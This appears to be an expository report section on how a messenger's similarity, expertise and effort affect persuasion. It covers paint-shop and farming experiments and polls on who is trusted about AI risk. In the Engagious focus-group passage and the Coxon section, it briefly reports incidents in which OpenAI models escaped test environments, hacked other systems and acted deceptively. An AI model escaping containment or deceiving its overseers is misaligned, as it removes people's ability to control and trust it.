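Brock (1965), in *Communicator-Recipient Similarity and Decision Change*, ran an experiment in the paint department of a shop. Once a customer had chosen a paint, a salesman recommended another at a higher or lower price. He told some customers that he had recently used about as much paint as they were buying, and others that he had used about twenty times as much. About 64 per cent of customers followed his advice when he said he had used a similar amount, against about 39 per cent when he said he had used far more. Customers were more likely to follow the advice of a salesman who had used a similar amount whether he recommended a more expensive paint or a cheaper one.

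Similarity in this experiment meant having done the same job, which is a kind of relevant knowledge. A customer painting one bedroom wants to know how a paint performs there, and a salesman who has just painted a bedroom can tell her. The salesman who had used more paint presumably knew more about it, but that doesn't establish that similarity beat expertise. The experiment cannot show whether customers liked the similar salesman more or thought his experience more useful.

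Woodside and Davenport (1974), in *The Effect of Salesman Similarity and Expertise on Consumer Purchasing Behavior*, varied similarity and expertise independently. A salesperson in a music shop offered customers buying tapes a cleaner for their tape player, priced at about two dollars. The salesperson claimed either to share the customer's taste in music or to prefer something else, and either explained how the cleaner worked or admitted to knowing little about it. The table gives the approximate percentage of customers who bought the cleaner, with about 30 customers in each cell.

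| Salesperson | Knew the product | Did not know the product | Effect of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared the customer's taste | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Had different taste | 53 | 13 | 40 |
| Effect of shared taste | 27 | 17 | |

On average, knowledge raised sales by 45 percentage points and shared taste by 22. This 23-point difference equals the gap between the knowledgeable salesperson with different taste (53%) and the ignorant one with the same taste (30%), who resemble the nuclear engineer and the ML colleague without a record. The difference has a plausible range of about −1 to 48 points, so knowledge probably mattered more, but the experiment is too small to be sure. Shared taste added 10 points more when the salesperson knew the product, but the standard error was about 16, so the experiment is also too small to tell whether knowledge and shared taste reinforce each other.

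The size of each effect also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each feature. Admitting ignorance of a product while trying to sell it is an extreme lack of expertise, whereas liking different music is a mild difference. The expertise treatment also included an explanation of the cleaner, which gave customers reasons to buy it. Some of the 45 points may be due to that explanation, which someone with no expertise could have read from a card.

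Shared taste in music has little to do with tape cleaners, so it is a purer form of similarity than Brock's. It still carries some information, because a customer may suppose that someone who likes the same records wants the same things from a tape player. Customers may rely on similarity in this way mainly when they cannot judge a product themselves. In later work, Kwan and Wyer found that a similar salesperson did better with unfamiliar products and a dissimilar one with familiar products. They suggest that customers sometimes see a salesperson as a source of help and sometimes as someone whose persuasion they should resist.

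### Farmers who teach farmers

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, followed messengers in 168 villages in Malawi for two farming seasons. They published the trial in 2019 as *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication*, but the figures here come from the 2014 version. In four dry districts, the messengers taught pit planting, or sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. In four wetter districts, they taught a method of making compost.

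The researchers randomly assigned each village a type of messenger, or none:

- a government extension worker, whose job is to advise farmers
- one "lead farmer", who was better educated and had more land than most
- five "peer farmers", whom the village chose as ordinary and representative

Extension workers trained the lead and peer farmers. In about half the villages of each type, messengers could earn a reward if enough other farmers learned the technique in the first year and adopted it in the second. Extension workers could win a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser, and peer farmers a package of seeds each. The rewards were worth at most about $80 per village, whichever type of messenger taught there.

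The table gives each result without and with the reward. Activities are meetings or demonstrations, and adoption figures are percentage-point differences from the 48 villages with no messenger. In those villages, about 1 per cent of farmers used pit planting and 25 per cent made compost.

| Messenger | Households reporting an activity (%) | Pit planting | Compost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension worker | 45 / 64 | +2.2 / +5.5 | −3.5 / +19.0 |
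| Lead farmer | 36 / 63 | +0.2 / +6.3 | −4.9 / +14.4 |
| Peer farmers | 35 / 75 | +1.7 / +10.2 | −7.3 / +26.1 |

Without rewards, hardly anyone persuaded farmers to adopt pit planting or composting. With rewards, peer farmers did best. The evidence that they outperformed lead farmers was fairly strong for pit planting (p = 0.045) and weaker for composting (p = 0.076). They clearly outperformed extension workers on pit planting, but the difference on composting could easily be due to chance.

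The researchers inspected farms for compost heaps and, in a subset of villages, fields for planting pits, so the results do not rest only on what farmers may have said to please an interviewer. In that subset, adoption with rewarded peer farmers was 13.6 percentage points higher than in villages without a messenger, slightly more than farmers' own reports implied.

### Effort and credibility

A messenger's effort is the work she does to get the message across, such as learning the material, holding meetings and visiting people. Her credibility is how far people believe her once they have heard the message. A hard-working messenger whom few people believe can win as many converts as a trusted one who makes little effort, so we cannot separate effort from credibility by counting converts.

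The model that BenYishay and Mobarak use makes this exact. A farmer is unsure how to use a new technique on her own land, and her initial uncertainty is σ². The messenger puts in effort ρ (rho), and *d* is the distance between his farming conditions and hers. After hearing from him, her remaining uncertainty is

*V* = 1 / [1/σ² + (ρ/*d*)²]

and she adopts the technique if *V* is low enough. Effort and distance enter only as a ratio. If σ² is 1, a messenger at distance 1 who makes an effort of 2 reduces her uncertainty to 0.2, and so does a messenger at distance 2 who makes an effort of 4. As with knowledge and honesty in the Bayesian model, the listener's final belief cannot separate the two. A researcher has to measure effort directly.

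Similarity to the audience also affects how hard messengers work. A messenger whose farm is like most others needs to do less to convince each farmer, so the same reward gives the messenger more reason to try. Rewarded peer farmers may therefore have worked harder because they resembled their audience.

If adoption rises in proportion to the share of households reporting an activity, the trial gives a rough idea of how much effort mattered. With rewards, peer farmers reached 75 per cent of households and raised pit planting by 10.2 points. Had they reached only 63 per cent, as the lead farmers did, the gain would have been about 8.6 points, still above the lead farmers' 6.3. Wider reach would therefore explain about two fifths of the peer farmers' advantage in pit planting and a third of their advantage in compost.

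This calculation probably understates effort, because it counts a lively demonstration and a dull meeting as the same. The reward roughly doubled the share of households that peer farmers reached, but increased their effect on pit planting sixfold. Rewarded peer farmers had also learned more, scoring about 20 percentage points higher on a test of the technique than untrained farmers in other villages who would have been chosen as peers. Unrewarded peer farmers scored only about 5 points higher than that comparison group, so they had little knowledge to pass on, even if their neighbours trusted them.

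Rewarded peers were also more likely to use the technique on their own land, and where they did, more of their neighbours adopted it. Other farmers can see healthy maize in a neighbour's field for themselves, so a peer farmer who grows it depends less on being believed.

Credibility ratings would again have pointed to the wrong messenger, as they did with the doctor and the layperson in the flu video. In villages without a messenger, people rated potential lead farmers as slightly more trustworthy than potential peer farmers (3.58 against 3.45 on a four-point scale) and as better at farming (2.88 against 2.71). These villagers were also more likely to be related to lead farmers and to talk to them daily. Peer farmers' main advantage was comparability. Villagers said that 43 per cent of peer farmers, but only 34 per cent of lead farmers, had farms no larger than the villagers' own.

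Among rewarded peer farmers, those whose farms were comparable to other villagers' were the most persuasive. A peer farmer whose farm everyone considered comparable would have raised adoption by an estimated 36 points more than one whose farm nobody did, though the standard error is 20 points. Peers with more relatives in the village did no better than others. This looks less like group loyalty than like Brock's finding that paint buyers listened to someone who had done a job like theirs. A farmer with little land and fertiliser learns more from the harvest of someone in the same position than from a rich neighbour's.

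The peer farmers also had an advantage in numbers, since a village had either five of them or one lead farmer. BenYishay and Mobarak compared small villages that had a lead farmer with large villages that had peer farmers, so that each messenger had a similar number of households to reach. Rewarded peer farmers still led by 23 points across the two techniques. The difference in numbers is therefore unlikely to explain their lead, although five people can still divide the work and encourage each other.

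Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable than unrewarded ones. The reward could have damaged credibility instead, because a rewarded messenger has a reason to recommend the technique whether or not it works, which would raise *q* in the Bayesian model. Villagers may not have known about the reward, or the extra work may have impressed them. If effort improves a messenger's reputation, a researcher who measures credibility after the campaign will attribute some of the effect of effort to credibility.

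### Black patients and their doctors in Oakland

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, held formal expertise constant and varied only the doctor's race. They recruited Black men in barbershops and flea markets in and around Oakland, California, and 637 completed a visit to a clinic the researchers set up. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of six Black or eight non-Black doctors, all male.

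Each man first saw a photograph of his doctor on a tablet, alongside a standard statement that the doctor was licensed and practised locally. He then chose from four health checks and a flu vaccination, and could change his choices after meeting the doctor. The doctors knew that the study aimed to increase preventive care among Black men, but nobody told them that it was comparing doctors by race.

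The table gives the percentage of men who accepted each service after meeting a non-Black doctor. It also gives how many percentage points higher acceptance was with Black doctors, before and after the meeting.

| Service | Accepted from a non-Black doctor (%) | Black doctors' lead before meeting | Black doctors' lead after meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72 | 3 | 11 |
| Body mass index | 60 | 2 | 16 |
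| Diabetes test | 42 | 5 | 20 |
| Cholesterol test | 36 | 1 | 26 |
| Flu vaccination | 18 | −1 | 10 |

For flu, the first column covers men who were offered no money for the vaccination. Some other men were offered $5 or $10 for choosing it on the tablet, and kept the money even if they then declined because of a medical problem. Of the men who chose the vaccination with this incentive, 26 per cent of those with a non-Black doctor and 18 per cent of those with a Black doctor later declined it. A study that recorded only the choices on the tablet would not have shown these changes of mind or the effect of the doctor's race.

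None of the differences before the meeting was reliable, which suggests that the men did not simply object to a doctor of another race. This fits Pepinsky's online experiment, in which photographs and names of same-race experts made no difference. The doctor's race mattered once the men and the doctor talked. The leads on the diabetes test, the cholesterol test and the vaccination, which require a needle or a finger prick, are unlikely to be chance (p-values of 0.02 to 0.05), but the other two could be.

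Alsan and colleagues think that Black doctors communicated better with these men. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, about half chose a doctor of their own race as the most qualified, and around two thirds as the most likely to understand their concerns. At the clinic, men with Black doctors were 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health matters, and their doctors were 11 points more likely to write notes about them. But the standard errors are about as large as these estimates, so the direct evidence of better communication is weak.

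There is also some evidence that trust played a part. The doctor's race mattered most for the services that required a needle or a finger prick, which men may accept only from someone they trust. Among the 50 men who had said beforehand they did not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them, the effect on these services was about 14 points larger than among men who trusted doctors completely. Since the photograph had no effect, any extra trust must have developed during the visit. A man may accept a blood test because he got a better explanation from his doctor, or because he was more willing to believe the same explanation. Without recordings of the conversations, the study cannot separate these two reasons.

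A difference in effort is another possible explanation, because the doctors had no script. Black doctors spent about 4 minutes longer with each man, on top of an average of about 20. The difference fell to about 2 minutes after Alsan and colleagues adjusted for whether the men had an invasive service, which takes time. But if longer conversations persuaded men to have these services, the adjustment would remove some of the effect of effort along with the time the services themselves took.

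The doctors' actual skill may also have differed, although their stated qualifications did not. The two groups of doctors had similar experience and did about equally well on medical exam questions, and the men gave both nearly perfect ratings. Twelve clients who were not Black were also 20 percentage points less likely to accept the invasive services from Black doctors. They should have been more likely to accept if the Black doctors were better in general, but twelve people are too few to settle the matter.

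The magazine *City Journal* has called the study "fatally flawed" and objected to using it to justify matching patients and doctors by race. For separating identity from other qualities, the study's main weakness is that it had only 14 doctors, so a few unusually persuasive ones could create a gap between the groups. When Alsan and colleagues dropped the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black one, the Black doctors still led by about 11 points on the invasive services. They also calculated their p-values by reassigning race among the doctors in all 3,003 possible ways, which accounts for the small number of doctors. These checks make it less likely that the gap came from which doctors happened to be recruited, but all the doctors still came from one area and had chosen to spend their Saturdays, for pay, at a clinic for Black men.

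### Access and repeated contact

Every man in the clinic had equal access to his doctor, but access is unequal in ordinary life. In a national American survey, only 26 per cent of Black respondents who reported on their usual doctor had a Black one. In Malawi, about half of the government's extension posts were vacant, and each extension worker in the trial was responsible for 2,450 households on average. A peer farmer lived in the village and could answer a question the next morning. Some of the apparent influence of a fellow villager may therefore come from being nearby.

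Repeated contact can also change how long a messenger's advantage lasts. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the effect of the source had disappeared after four weeks. In Malawi, the messenger's effect was visible in the second season, but the messengers were still there to remind and help people.

An ML researcher who worries about AI may raise the subject with colleagues at lunch for a year, while a nuclear engineer gives one invited talk. If the ML researcher later leads more of the audience to change their research plans, the reason could be shared identity, a better grasp of the audience's work, or fifty more conversations. Experimenters could pay both messengers to hold the same number of recorded conversations with randomly assigned researchers. This field experiment would measure something closer to credibility, but would leave out the everyday access that makes colleagues useful messengers.

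## Surveys and message tests of AI warnings

Nobody appears to have run that field experiment on AI warnings, or published a simpler experiment that varies shared identity and expertise independently, with ML researchers or any other audience. Pollsters have asked people whom they trust on AI, campaigners have tested scripts and slogans, and journalists have followed the reaction to real warnings. Most of this evidence comes from the general public.

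### Whom people trust on AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults. Asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, respondents most often chose AI researchers at universities and international bodies. AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did well, while one in five respondents trusted no one.

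University researchers and engineers at AI companies both know how to train models, and the engineers have probably seen newer ones. But company staff were not among the leading answers in the full sample, and they matched university researchers only among the 15 per cent of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do. The other respondents probably discount the expertise of company staff because they doubt the staff's motives.

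The poll is less informative about shared identity, because the leading answers are all jobs or institutions, and a question about "guidance" prompts people to think of experts. One possible sign of shared identity is that the 16 per cent who were content for companies to keep developing superhuman AI as they do now included AI companies among their trusted sources, and 22 per cent of this group worked in technology. They may trust the companies as colleagues, or because they already agree with them.

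Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30 per cent trusted no one, so people can evidently worry about AI without trusting any of those who warn about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 per cent therefore held both views (73 + 74 − 100). These people share a fear that several company leaders have voiced. They may have picked it up from someone else, or they may fear AI partly because they distrust the people building it.

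Trust also depends on what someone is trusted to do. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts to do so. People who don't trust a company to make these decisions might still believe its warning that its own product is dangerous, unless they suspect it of using fear as marketing. Pollsters could test this by asking what people expect a company to say about its own products.

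Walter and colleagues found that AI scientists also have a poorer reputation than other scientists. Their survey measured credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit, and worry about unintended consequences lowered AI scientists' prudence ratings.

Prudence does not fit neatly into source credibility, because people can think a scientist competent and honest and still consider her reckless. An AI scientist who warns about unintended consequences also agrees with the public's main complaint about her profession, so her warning might make her seem more prudent, or it might make listeners ask why she helped build the technology. Survey participants rated scientists without hearing a warning, so their ratings do not show which effect a warning would have.

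Political ideology predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI science. A listener's politics should therefore affect her judgment of an AI scientist less than her judgment of a climate scientist, and an AI warning may divide people less than the wide gaps Kahan and colleagues found over climate suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* also reports that views of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life. Unfamiliarity alone therefore probably doesn't explain the low ratings.

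These polls all measure people's general opinion of a type of messenger, and a ranking by trust may not match a ranking by persuasion. The Black men in the flu experiment gave their lowest ratings to the man in the plain shirt, who persuaded them most.

### Tests of scripts and slogans

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results in words rather than percentages.

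The first script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may have trusted these men less, or they may have been harder to convince of catastrophic risks, whoever warned them. Musk had backed Donald Trump for president in 2024, which might have given conservatives a reason to listen to him, but the script presented the three men together, so his effect can't be separated from the others'. No one heard the script without the names, so it is also unclear whether the names convinced the liberals.

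For the second round, Engagious replaced the names with the story of a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. They now found the future risks plausible, which Engagious attributes to the real example.

That is a reasonable guess, but the firm removed the messengers and added the incident at the same time. It tested only two of the four possible combinations:

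| Script | Without the incident | With the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Musk, Altman and Amodei | First round | Not tested |
| Does not cite them | Not tested | Second round |

Suppose that 30 per cent of conservatives found the first script plausible and 60 per cent the second (invented numbers). The incident might have added all 30 points while the names made no difference. Or the names might have put off 15 per cent of listeners, in which case the incident added only 15 points. Engagious also rewrote other lines, so that the second script admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction and claimed that AI is dehumanising instead of that it makes people dumber.

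A real incident probably makes the messenger matter less, because listeners have to believe that it happened but don't have to trust anyone's forecast. Similarly, Malawian farmers could look at the maize in a neighbour's field and judge for themselves.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A pollster who asked only about policy would therefore have missed that the three names failed to convince conservatives.

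*Paper Summary*, an earlier test of communicating AI's existential risk to the American and Dutch public, had a similar problem. It showed people a video of Musk, a CNN item about Stephen Hawking, or articles from Salon and Vox. The speaker, outlet, format and arguments all changed together, so a difference between the results for Musk and Hawking might come from something in the videos other than the speaker.

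Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote and compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

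This method, called maximum difference scaling, gives only relative scores. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so some theme would come last even if all 18 messages were highly persuasive. Respondents also judged which messages would move them to act, and people can be poor judges of that. The Trump voters in the vaccine focus group had said Trump could not persuade them.

The test compared different tactics within each theme, including appeals to consensus, which rely partly on other people's authority, but it did not compare named speakers. For jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus. But with only three messages per theme, one unlucky wording can distort the result. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it.

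The weak result for existential risk therefore applies to short messages without a speaker, and a trusted speaker might have improved it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s in which voters were influenced mainly by opinion leaders in their own communities, but the test included no such person.

In a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, women were more concerned than respondents in general about AI's negative effects. The best-known insiders who had warned about AI by then, such as Hinton, Leike and Amodei, were men. If people needed a messenger of their own gender, women should have been less worried. But women may have other reasons to worry, such as the effects on their children or jobs, so a matching messenger might still have had some effect.

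### Changing only the source

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the messenger. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts described how AI could cut the energy use of buildings, and two described how much electricity AI itself could consume. The texts in each pair were almost identical, except that one credited a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article.

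Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table gives the change compared with people who read nothing.

| Text | Credited to science | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a difference of about 50 points, and the source made a difference of at most 2. The source had a significant effect on only one of the study's other outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI features (p = 0.036). The researchers measured 14 outcomes, each of which allows two comparisons of sources, one for the positive texts and one for the negative texts. Chance alone would produce about 1.4 significant results in 28 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, so the fridge result is probably a false positive.

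Expertise may still matter in messages about AI. The news articles reported scientists' findings, so readers could credit experts in every version. The texts also contained specific evidence, such as the claim that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A source may add little to such figures, but someone who hears that AI could kill everyone has less to go on besides the speaker.

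The researchers also sized their groups to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations. That is twice the average effect of the doorstep conversations in Broockman's experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect of the source. They did not vary shared identity, since most readers are neither scientists nor journalists.

### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the rest did not change theirs.

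There were two messengers. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. A Harvard audience may well have seen Kestin as one of their own. One of his questions was whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that questions like this may have had more effect on the self-described experts, some of whom lowered their estimates.

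These "experts" had rated how much they had heard or read about arguments that AI could pose an existential risk. They were not necessarily ML researchers.

The closest thing to a test of shared identity is a comparison of the 25 people who worked or studied at universities with the 64 who did not. Soares works outside academia, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their views changed. With so few academics, the comparison could have detected only a large difference, and some of them may not have seen him as an outsider.

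There was no control group, so social pressure after an hour in a room with the speaker could also explain part of the rise, although the surveys were anonymous. People who left early and missed the second survey may have been less impressed. The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

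### Coxon and the insiders before him

Several AI researchers had left their jobs and warned about AI before Coxon did. Comparing the responses gives a rough idea of how much the messenger mattered. The table draws on Lichtenberg's account and on The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

| Messenger | Standing | Reach | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
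| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks | Interview in the *New York Times* | ChatGPT was new, and data centres were not yet a political issue |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Led alignment work at OpenAI | 6.1 million views on X | Many people saw it as part of an internal company drama |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Worked on Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Opinion was just turning against data centres |
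| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | About three years in AI research, four months at Anthropic | Over 100 million views within days | Most people opposed local data centres, and senior colleagues backed him |

Coxon's post received about 16 times as many views as Leike's. If expertise determined the response, Hinton and Leike should have received far more attention than Coxon. Shared identity cannot explain the pattern either, because all four were insiders to ML researchers and outsiders to the public.

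Coxon's claim was more alarming than Leike's and easier to repeat. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg nonetheless calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, and The Next Web also attributes the difference to the scale of the reaction, not to the argument.

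Lichtenberg puts most weight on timing. By September 2026, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and at least 71 per cent in two other polls opposed having one nearby. Two OpenAI models had also reportedly escaped a test environment that summer. People who were already angry about AI, or had just heard about the escape, may have been more willing to share a warning.

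Colleagues' support may have mattered too. According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive after Hubinger backed it. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A listener can learn a lot from such support if she thinks the speakers reached their views independently. In the earlier worked example, one warning from a speaker with a reliability of 0.40 raised her belief from 0.20 to 0.37. A second, independent warning from an equally reliable speaker would raise it to 0.58. If she thinks the second speaker is only repeating a view that everyone at the company shares, her belief should stay close to 0.37.

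Coxon also claimed that AI researchers sincerely hold these fears. A current employee is about as expert on that question as anyone can be, even if nobody is an expert on extinction. Some of the support for Coxon may therefore have convinced people that the researchers were afraid, but not that they were right.

Politicians then passed the warning on. Cruz and Sanders both took it seriously, so Republicans and Democrats each heard about the danger from someone on their own side. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed the message as part of a "doom loop". Republican voters might therefore have heard one fellow Republican take the warning seriously and another dismiss it.

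Luck could also explain part of the difference. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Research on the related "information cascade" suggests that arbitrary events often start these cascades, such as a few well-followed accounts sharing a post early. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a post's reach is not evidence about its author's credibility.

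The number of views Coxon's post received also doesn't show that people changed their minds, since it includes people who scoffed. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before Coxon's warning. The question was about daily life, so opinions about extinction may have changed without affecting the answers. But one might have expected a warning that reached so many people to have some visible effect on general attitudes.

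The four warnings differ in their authors, claims, timing and supporters, so nobody can calculate how much each factor contributed. Still, comparing them makes it unlikely that either the insider's expertise or his profession was the main reason for the size of the response to Coxon.

### What is known about ML researchers as an audience

The nearest thing to a messenger experiment on ML researchers is part of Field's survey of AI experts. Field randomly assigned each of them one of four texts:

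- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals
- an older warning by Bill Joy about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a baseline

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

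Two thirds of the participants were academics, like Russell, who is also an authority on AI. Their preference for his text could therefore come from shared identity or from his expertise. It could equally come from the text itself, since each author wrote about different things in a different style. Some participants objected to the argument rather than the author, complaining that the text they read extrapolated from trends on a graph.

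Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.84 standard deviations. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces this threshold to about 0.6, still a very large effect for a five-minute reading. Field's results therefore don't rule out a substantial effect of the author.

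Larger surveys describe what ML researchers already believe, which affects how they will see a colleague who warns them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 recently published AI researchers in the summer of 2024. About 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, while about 5 per cent named hype.

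A colleague whose main worry is extinction would be untypical in Turner's sense, and an audience that worries about hype may suspect the colleague of adding to it. But the question asked for only one worry, and someone can take extinction seriously while worrying more about misinformation. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both statements. These people might accept a colleague's warning in principle and still think he exaggerates.

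The O'Donovan survey is more than two years old, and only about 8 per cent of those invited responded. Since then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have signed the letter on pacing development. These signatories differ from the survey's respondents, three quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations. An academic may regard an Anthropic employee as a fellow ML researcher or as a representative of industry.

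O'Donovan and colleagues also question whether AI researchers are experts on the future of AI. They criticise surveys that ask researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, because this treats researchers as having special knowledge of it. ML researchers who agree will discount a colleague's forecast as much as an engineer's. Others may assume that skill at building AI carries over to predicting its dangers, and Oldmeadow's laboratory results suggest that people assume this more readily about members of their own group.

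Polls of the general public are a poor substitute for surveys of ML researchers. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who said they worked in AI or ML supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, yet 52 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development. Some must have supported both, which suggests they were agreeing with whatever the pollsters proposed.

### How to read a new test

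Suppose a campaign group announces that a warning from Geoffrey Hinton "beat" the same warning from a nuclear safety engineer by 20 points. Four checks help interpret that result.

1. **Identify the audience.** If the participants were ML researchers, Hinton was an insider. If they were ordinary voters, both messengers were outside experts, and one of them was famous. The result would then say nothing about shared identity.

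2. **Place each messenger by shared identity and expertise.** For ML researchers, Hinton is an insider with some standing on the question, and the engineer is an outsider whose expertise they may or may not recognise. Shared identity, expertise and fame could all contribute to the 20 points. To estimate the effect of identity, the group would need insiders and outsiders with the same stated record, as in the invented experiment on ML researchers. To estimate the effect of expertise, it would need messengers from the same profession with different records.

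3. **List what else changed.** Check whether both groups read the same words and evidence, in the same format and at the same time, and whether the researchers assigned people to messengers at random. Count the messengers too, because one engineer may be unusually dull. If the engineer's text described reactor accidents while Hinton's described neural networks, the test compared two arguments as well as two people.

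4. **Find out what the researchers measured.** To measure a change in belief, they need to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, and compare the answers with those of a randomly chosen group that saw no warning. Questions about whether people trust Hinton or found his warning compelling measure liking, and view counts measure reach. If the group asked ML researchers whom they would rather hear from, Hinton could win by 20 points even if the engineer would have changed more minds.
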